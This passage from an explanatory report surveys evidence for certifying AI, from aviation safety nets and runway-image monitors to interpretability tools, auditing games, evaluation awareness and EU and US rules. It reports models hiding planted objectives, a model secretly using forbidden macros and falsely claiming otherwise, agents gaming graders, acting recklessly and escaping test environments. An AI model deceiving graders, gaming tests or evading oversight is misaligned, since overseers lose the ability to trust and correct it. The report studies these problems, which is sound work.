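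More fundamentally, the argument for innocuity works only if the list of failure conditions is complete, which the report acknowledges is hard to prove for such systems. The report also leaves open how to define an unsuitable image, how to measure a network's probability of failure, and how to test whether a dataset represents the real world. Its example data come from one simulated runway and a camera on the right wing.

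A regulator that read this argument would know what evidence to request and how each piece relates to an accident. It couldn't yet conclude that the system is safe, because the report supplies little of that evidence and does not represent FAA policy. The researchers ask whether explainability could become part of such arguments. The landing-system monitor is one candidate because it addresses their question about unsuitable images. However, it examines the inside of the network, while their filter works on the image before the network receives it.

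### Correcting the network's mistakes in advance

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center avoid the need to understand the network. They study collision avoidance systems, which tell a pilot or a drone how to turn, climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Engineers can calculate the best advice for each combination of distance, direction and other factors, and store it in a table. For ACAS X, a new family of such systems, even a heavily reduced table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have about half a gigabyte of memory.

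A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but it makes mistakes. A *safety net* corrects them. Engineers run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks the stored corrections first:

```
if situation in corrections:
    return corrections[situation]
return network(situation)
```

If the table had 1,000 entries and the network got 970 right, the system would store the correct answers for the other 30. A less accurate network would be just as safe, but would need more memory for corrections. In the best designs, the network was right at least 97% of the time. The complete system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal maneuvers, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

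This gives an authority a much stronger conclusion than either of the other approaches. The engineers have checked every entry in the table, and the system gives the same advice as the table for each one. The reviewer doesn't have to know why the network gets any of them right.

The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and a real aircraft is usually somewhere between them. An earlier study used mathematical verification to cover whole regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues check many more situations, but only one point at a time. They also use simplified versions of ACAS X, and the tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger. The safety net will also reproduce any bad advice in the table.

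The method also needs a complete list of correct answers. Collision avoidance has one because engineers calculated the table before anyone trained a network. No such list exists for runway images, so a safety net cannot replace interpretability in the landing system.

### Has any authority certified one?

No authority appears to have certified a learned component for a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA would not accept one under its 2024 limits. EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI assistance for flight crews as something the industry is exploring, and mentions no approved system. One of the cockpit systems that developers presented at EASA's conference that month helps crews compare their options, but its maker says in a product description quoted by Ryan that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

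Researchers have made more progress at lower assurance levels. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that machine learning can fit existing development processes up to Level C, for example in software that recognizes runway signs. These demonstrations show that approval may be feasible, but not that an authority has granted it.

Authorities most need new evidence, such as interpretability, at Levels A and B, where EASA doesn't yet accept neural networks. Companies can gain the experience that EASA wants at Level C and below, but they have little reason to pay for interpretability there if existing methods are good enough.

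## What can interpretability and control evidence show about frontier models?

Interpretability has revealed problems in frontier models that the models' answers alone did not, but it cannot yet show that a model has no such problems. It is therefore a useful addition to existing tests, but to replace one, it would have to be good at ruling flaws out.

### What the main methods do

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Researchers can learn from these numbers in several ways.

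A *probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a simple, boring technique that works.

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into recurring patterns, called *features*, much like the atoms in the landing-system study. Training does not give the features meanings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a person or a model has to read the text that activates each feature most strongly and name the feature.

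*Causal interventions* change an activation to see how the output changes. Activation patching is one kind. Another is *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to the activation while the model generates text.

The newest tools describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about an activation, while a *natural language autoencoder* describes the activation without being given a question.

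| Method | Claim it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about a chosen property | Whether the model uses that information |
| Learned features | A concept is active, even if nobody thought to look for it | Whether the name is right, and which concepts the features miss |
| Causal intervention | This part of the activation affects the output | Whether it has the same effect in other situations |
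| Description in words | A hypothesis about what the model is representing | Whether each statement in the description is true |

### From activations to words

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built natural language autoencoders for three of those models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they work. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, and score them by

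fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation).

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and the tools for the Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer on readable summaries, in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be tracking at that point in a text. This helps, but it also means that a description may sound like a thought partly because the verbalizer learned from examples written that way.

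A causal intervention gives better evidence that a description matches something real. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model started the second, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

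In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence than the couplet experiment because the edit did not contain the answer. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

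### A description can be useful and still be wrong

A description of an activation can be accurate enough to identify it and still contain a false claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions could be matched to the right activation out of 40, where chance is 2.5%. The match was right 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% of the time when one claim in each description was replaced by a false one. The false claim increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle, by only 0.06 degrees, while substituting the description of a different activation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

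A good reconstruction score is very weak evidence of whether any single claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got slightly more encouraging results when they deleted claims instead of replacing them. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. They also found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

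All these checks test claims about the text the model was reading, because researchers can compare those claims with the text. Researchers have no comparable record for checking claims about the model's reasoning, which matter more to a regulator.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether a written description of a model's activation can show what influenced its answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 31 multiple-choice questions. A mark appeared beside the correct answer in the first 30 and beside a wrong answer in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. Another model then read the description of the activation at the mark and judged whether the mark had influenced the answer. Bazzani and Mossing improved the tool that writes the descriptions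 in several ways, including giving it activations from many layers, and most of their other test results got better. The result on this test did not, and it also did not improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps. The activation may not contain information about the mark's influence, in which case a better description would not help.

### The 2025 auditing game

In an *auditing game*, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and challenge others to find it. Anthropic researchers ran one in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They invented an Oxford study that listed 52 biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers added documents about the study to the model's training text, then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. *AuditBench*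 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective.

However, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier versions of the game depended crucially on access to the model's training data. An auditor who can search that data may find the fake study without learning much from the activations. The researchers therefore repeated the game with AI agents as auditors, some of which had no access to the data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents able to read descriptions of activations found the objective 12 to 15% of the time. Agents without these descriptions found it less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

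The descriptions clearly helped, but the researchers took activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Tools trained on a later layer described individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to examine.

A success rate of 15% also makes a clean audit nearly worthless as reassurance. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit that would find it 15% of the time finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to

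(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%.

Repeating the audit would help if the runs were independent, but agents that use the same tool on the same model will probably miss the same things. A positive finding is much more useful than a negative one because investigators can check it in other ways.

### AuditBench

Testing only one model with one flaw is narrow, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each was a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests. They trained some models on demonstrations of the behavior and others on documents describing it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that penalized confessions.

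An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This scoring is generous, since a real auditor would not know which of the ten to believe. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised that to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, a method that does not involve interpretability.

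The interpretability tools helped in only one of the four groups:

| Training on the behavior | Training against confession | Average change with interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

A tool can make an investigation worse by giving the agent false leads. One kind of steering, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the agent had good evidence but misread it. For instance, features about the input and output formats of programming contests pointed toward a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles instead.

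Interpretability also had clear successes. In one group, the agent noticed a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs without extra tools and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But it noticed the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't use interpretability. Credit for interpretability should depend on how it compares with the best alternative, and on this benchmark it usually does worse.

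### Planted flaws and natural flaws

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. The term comes from biology, where researchers study mice and fruit flies in place of people. All the models in the auditing game and AuditBench are model organisms. Researchers need model organisms because they can't measure how often a tool finds hidden flaws unless they already know where some are.

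The method of planting a flaw can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The activations still revealed the quirk much more clearly in some models than in others.

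The quirk was often harder for interpretability tools to detect when the researchers mixed it into a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident. Quirks that a model learned by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder still to detect. The models had only about a billion weights, so the exact results may not apply to frontier models. But the results show that a tool's score on model organisms depends heavily on how researchers made them.

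In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in ordinary use, rather than planting flaws, and found its causes by experiment. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called `max` and `min`, but `max` did not set the maximum. After the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in one of 30 responses.

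The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behavior. Sometimes they gave it only the conversation, and sometimes they also let it use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved its predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them.

This result helps explain the successes on model organisms. A planted secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something already in the prompt, such as a parameter name, and the hard part is recognizing that it matters. The tools usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior. But when the change to the prompt did affect the behavior, the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked the cause to the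 behavior only 0.6% of the time.

The study excluded causal interventions because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment that Opus had to predict. It also covered only behaviors that researchers can explain by editing a prompt, which doesn't require interpretability. A regulator would want interpretability for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. Failure on the easier questions is still a bad sign for harder ones like this.

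### How developers use internal evidence

Anthropic already uses interpretability when it examines new models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of their activations mentioned the wrong language long before it appeared in the answer, and sometimes before the prompt contained any obvious hint of it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

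In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written output never mentioned this. According to Bazzani and Mossing, Anthropic's researchers also found signs of hidden reasoning about a grader while training Claude Opus 4.8.

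Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, was published in June 2026. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that evidence from inside the model indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive. If this is correct, better instructions probably won't fix the behavior, because the model already represents the actions as wrong. They might have helped if the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

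The faulty translations are the most convincing of these examples because the researchers confirmed the hypothesis without relying on the tool. They used the tool to find where to look, but most of the evidence for the explanation came from the training data. Even in finding where to look, the tool may have helped less than it seems, because Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each of four published cases, including the translations, from a description of the behavior alone.

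### Models that recognize tests

*Test recognition*, which researchers call evaluation awareness, makes behavioural evaluations less informative because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, as a driver slows down on spotting a police car. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it toward blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often mentioned that the scenarios looked like tests, and the company wrote that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

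Internal evidence can also show that a model recognizes a test when its answers don't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal state at 50 random tokens of each response and checked whether any of them referred to a test. According to Anthropic, at least one did in 16% of responses to a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for a standard programming benchmark and under 1% for ordinary use of Claude.

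Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually recognized, so the researchers tested whether the measured rate of test recognition changed as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like genuine requests, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Steering the model toward or away from recognizing a test also changed the rate in the expected direction.

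The figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognizes one. A response counts if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test, so if each description had a one in 1,000 chance of being flagged by mistake, about 5% of responses would be counted wrongly.

The method also misses a lot. hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarizes a breakdown from the Mythos Preview system card:

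| What Anthropic found in each turn of its behavior tests | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of test recognition | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Mentioned in the output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model openly mentioned being tested in 1.1% of turns, but the internal method clearly detected this in only about a quarter of those, or 0.3% of all turns. It may have missed some because it did not examine the right tokens. These are the only turns in which the output provides an independent check on the method. Because the method did poorly on them, the true rate of silent recognition could be well above 6.5%.

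Anthropic judged that the overall rate, about 29% of whole conversations, was low enough that it could still understand the model's behavior reasonably well when it also used other evidence. Later models' behavior has not been easier to understand. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's account of the Mythos 5 system card, reports that the model showed hidden signs of recognizing it was being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating was a particular risk.

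### What outside reviewers made of it

METR, an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's *sabotage risk reports*, which estimate the risk that a model's own actions will contribute to a catastrophe. In the first report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

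METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could have analyzed some of it further. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, an automated summary, adds that METR was concerned that the model might recognize tests, which might weaken the assessment, and that some bad behavior might have gone undetected.

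METR does not always agree. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerned a different risk from the same model, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR also used internal evidence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, another automated summary, METR cited a case in which an agent cheated on a problem and then widened a margin of error to make its answer look plausible. Features associated with strategic manipulation were active at the time. According to the same summary, METR warned that methods of detecting bad behavior may be overfitted, meaning they work mainly on the cases their developers had in mind.

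By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, referring to the company's August risk report, attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic therefore changed its estimate because of how models had behaved rather than because of readings of their activations.

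Most of the research on these tools comes from Anthropic or its fellowship program, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on Claude models without access to their activations. The researchers published many of the negative results themselves, but a regulator would still need someone independent to take the measurements.

### When training works against the measure

Training a model to improve a measure can make the measure misleading, much as suppressing extra heartbeats did in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Natural language autoencoders provide a small example. To reduce false claims in the autoencoders' descriptions, Bazzani and Mossing used another model to reward true statements and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since a description that makes few definite claims is rarely wrong. Doing it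 only briefly at the end of training worked much better.

They also found that the reconstruction score kept improving after some useful information began to disappear from the descriptions. For example, descriptions taken just before the model answered a math problem became less likely to mention a plausible method of solving it. A company that reported only the rising score would mislead a regulator about the tool's value.

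Training can also weaken a measure it did not target. AuditBench trained models not to confess in words, but did not train them to fool interpretability tools. The tools still did not help on the models with the stricter training.

Even choosing between finished models can make a score look better than it should. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest deception score. That score will be unusually good even if the versions' scores differ only because of noise. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the developer had used a measurement during training or selection, and would ideally have another measurement that the developer had not used. Finding and fixing the cause of a bad score, as Anthropic did with the faulty translations, is safer than optimizing for a lower score.

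### Can interpretability reliably find deception?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The urgency of interpretability* (April 2025) that training might produce models that deceive people or seek power, and that developers need something like an "MRI for AI" to find out. Behavior alone may not reveal these tendencies, because a deceptive model would try to hide them. Amodei also expected that understanding models better would help developers set limits on model errors, making the models easier to use where mistakes are dangerous. According to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*, the goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

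Nanda (2025) replied to this kind of optimism the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda did not expect current research, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. Interpretability tools make errors, researchers rarely know the right answer to check their results against, and it is very hard to prove that deception is absent. A search can miss something the model stores in a form the tool cannot read.

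Nanda saw interpretability as one layer of defense among several. He did not conclude that regulators should go back to relying on behavior, since a sufficiently capable model could also get around behavioral tests. By December 2025, his team had moved from trying to understand models completely to methods it could check on concrete tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

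Amodei and Nanda agree that interpretability is valuable and differ mainly on how reliable it can become. The results from 2026 support Nanda's view. Interpretability tools found one planted objective in at most 15% of runs without training data, trailed simpler methods on AuditBench and did not help predict natural behaviors. Amodei's deadline has not passed, and the tools are improving, but reaching his goal would require detecting a high share of the flaws that nobody planted. Researchers cannot yet measure that share because they don't know how many they have missed.

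Control evidence avoids part of this problem because it concerns the safeguards around a model, not the model's honesty. But the claim that those safeguards would prevent serious harm assumes that the testers are at least as good at finding weaknesses as the model would be, that the model has not hidden some of its abilities, and that the safeguards work in daily use as they did in the test. Each new model can make the first two assumptions less certain, so a control result for one model does not automatically apply to its successor.

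## What evidence do AI laws and government testers accept now?

As of December 2026, laws on frontier models mostly require developers to explain how they assess risk, but let them choose the method. A company can therefore start using a deception probe without asking permission. However, few officials are required to decide how much weight the probe's readings deserve as evidence.

| Regime | Evidence it calls for | Who judges the evidence | How a new method can enter |
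|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act and its Code of Practice | Model evaluations, risk estimates and a written justification for releasing the model | The European Commission's AI Office | The developer uses it and justifies it on request |
| California: SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | State officials | The developer writes it into its framework |
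| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A more detailed framework and faster incident reports | State officials | The developer writes it into its framework |
| Illinois: SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An annual independent audit | An auditor | It depends on the standard the auditor applies |
| US government: Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of hacking ability, for developers who take part | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA changes its tests |
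| United Kingdom | Whatever developers agree to share | The AI Security Institute, which has no power to enforce its findings | The institute tries it in its own research |

### Europe's standards

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Both sets of rules use an approach from European product law, in which the law states a requirement in broad terms and the Commission asks European standards organizations to work out the details. The finished document becomes a *harmonised standard* once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A company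 can use other methods, but it then has to prove that they are adequate.

The first harmonised AI standard, EN 18286:2026, arrived only in October 2026. The Commission announced the reference to it on October 19, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management for high-risk systems, meaning how a company organizes and documents its work. If a company follows the standard, an authority could presume that it has proper procedures for choosing and running tests, but not that any particular test detects deception.

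The standards organizations have more time for the rest than the Act originally gave them. An amendment moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

The process has also drawn complaints that outsiders can't see enough of it, as the FAA's methods of compliance did. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness. Openness also matters for lock-in, because people who don't know why a committee chose a test can't easily tell when the reason no longer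 applies.

No harmonised standard appears to cover frontier models yet, so most of their developers follow a Code of Practice instead.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Independent experts spent nine months drafting its *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part relevant here. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under the Act.

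A company can legally use new methods without signing the Code, but doing so is inconvenient. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it should explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission advertises less paperwork and more legal certainty for companies that sign. The Code is therefore optional in much the same way as ASTM's standards for small airplanes.

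Before releasing a model, a signatory goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyzes each risk, using evaluations of the model and other information.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the analysis.
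4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report, which is close to a safety case. The report has to justify the release and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also contains all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

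The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, model organisms and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. None of these is compulsory, but every evaluation needs three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** The result is accurate in the test setting. For the probe, the developer might show that it used enough labeled answers and kept the test answers out of the probe's training.
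- **External validity:** The result is a good guide to behavior outside the test. This would be the hardest quality to show for the probe.
- **Reproducibility:** Other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

### Interpretability, control and alternative methods

The chapter requires that evaluators get adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate, access to model activations". This allows for interpretability work, though the chapter never uses the word "interpretability". A developer could cite "as appropriate" as grounds to refuse access to activations, and must also consider whether wider access would make the model less secure.

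The Code also lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk. Developers must therefore consider whether their models are too opaque, but they don't have to use any particular tool to examine the models' internal workings.

Control evidence fits the Code more easily. Developers must test their safeguards against attack, and the testing must be more thorough the more the release decision depends on those safeguards. V&V 40 takes much the same approach to computer models. The Code's examples of safeguards include emerging ones for "defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations", which is close to a definition of AI control.

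Under one of the Code's recitals (introductory statements of principle), developers deserve recognition if they demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are more efficient. This principle is easier to apply to a safeguard than to a measurement. A new filter can block as many attacks as the old one at a lower cost, but a probe doesn't by itself make a model safer. To show that a probe is as good as another evaluation, a developer would have to know how many real deceptions each one misses, and nobody can measure that yet.

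A developer that relies on an innovative method must also keep a record of its reasons and give it to the AI Office on request. But the Code doesn't require the AI Office to ask for the record or to tell the developer what it thinks of the method.

The Code's definitions leave much of the judgment to the industry. "Best practice" means whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, while the "state of the art" is research that goes further. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so a handful of developers could decide what counts as best practice. According to the European Commission, signatories also have a taskforce for applying the Code coherently, which the AI Office chairs. Signatories could discuss new methods there, though an emphasis on coherence may favor methods that everybody already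 uses.

The Code protects fairly well against lock-in. It lists a material improvement in evaluation methods among the reasons to update a Model Report, and developers must usually update the reports on their most capable models every six months anyway. The lead drafters also recommended reviewing the chapter itself about every two years.

### Credit for similar models

In one situation the Code specifies what a developer may leave out. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model, with regard to a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

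1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from differences too small to matter.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. This resembles the credit the FAA gives to old tests of a similar wing or seat. The reference model must have completed a full assessment, so a chain of comparisons is not enough, as with the FAA's seat models. Models released before the Code are an exception and can serve as references without a full assessment.

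The comparison detects new abilities better than new objectives. Benchmarks can show that a model has not improved at biology, but the third condition covers a hidden objective only if the developer knows about it. The rule is also of little use for the most advanced models, because they usually score higher than their predecessors.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also request information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's AI Office could therefore try an interpretability tool on a model itself, instead of relying on the developer's account.

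The Commission's first big cases concern safety incidents, not methods of evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such tests as research, according to an October article in The Next Web. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model does exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may lack the power to demand control evidence about a model that a company is still testing.

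The AI Office also needs staff who can judge the evidence it receives. When the Code came out, its lead drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised the existing staff but warned that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. The office would need someone doing that to notice a promising new method.

The Commission has since published guidance on parts of the Code. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company, including who should check that its risk management is adequate. Similar guidance on evaluation methods would help more with the probe, because putting the right person in charge of a test doesn't ensure that the test works.

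### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with stricter rules for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and work with outside parties. As Kodama and Chen explain, the framework is binding, and breaking it can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. Usually every three months, large developers also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

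SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a developer can't get credit for using a new method in place of a required one. A developer can add a deception probe to its framework, but its lawyers may advise against a binding promise to use an experimental method that might not work on the next model. The company could then use the probe without mentioning it, and the state wouldn't learn how well it worked.

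*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. This is meant to produce better evidence for future policies. According to the report, California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

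Some of that evidence should come from incident reports. For example, a developer has 15 days to report that a model has used deception to subvert its controls, unless this happened in an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior. These reports could reveal weaknesses in control measures that worked in testing. But as with the FAA's optional safety equipment, a list of failures doesn't show how often the measures succeeded.

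New York's RAISE Act is mostly similar to California's law. From January 1, 2027, it will require more detailed frameworks and give developers 72 hours to report incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). How much these audits can show depends on the standard the auditors apply.

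The easiest standard to apply would be the company's own framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to run a deception probe on every new model and to investigate if the probe flags more than 1% of answers. An auditor can check the records to confirm that the company ran the probe and investigated when required. But the company could pass this audit every year even if the probe misses most deception.

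The auditor would need an agreed way of testing probes, and preferably a pass mark, to judge the probe itself. No such standard seems to exist for frontier models. The EU's new quality management standard could help an auditor review a company's procedures, but it was not written to determine whether a probe works. The Code's three qualities are closer to such a standard, although two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a result has external validity.

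An audit of procedures would still be useful, because it could reveal that a company had quietly dropped a test, or had trained 20 versions of a model and reported only the best score. But if the first audit firms write their own checklists, developers will prepare for whatever those lists contain, and a checklist from 2028 could become the standard without anyone having decided that it should.

### The federal government's secret benchmarks

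President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary federal testing of one AI ability, hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies are to build a classified set of benchmarks. The NSA director then decides which models meet a classified threshold and become "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers to give it these models up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access.

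One advantage of secret tests is that developers can't train a model to get a particular score on them. Behavioural evaluations are also a reasonable way to test hacking ability, although interpretability might help detect a model that hides it.

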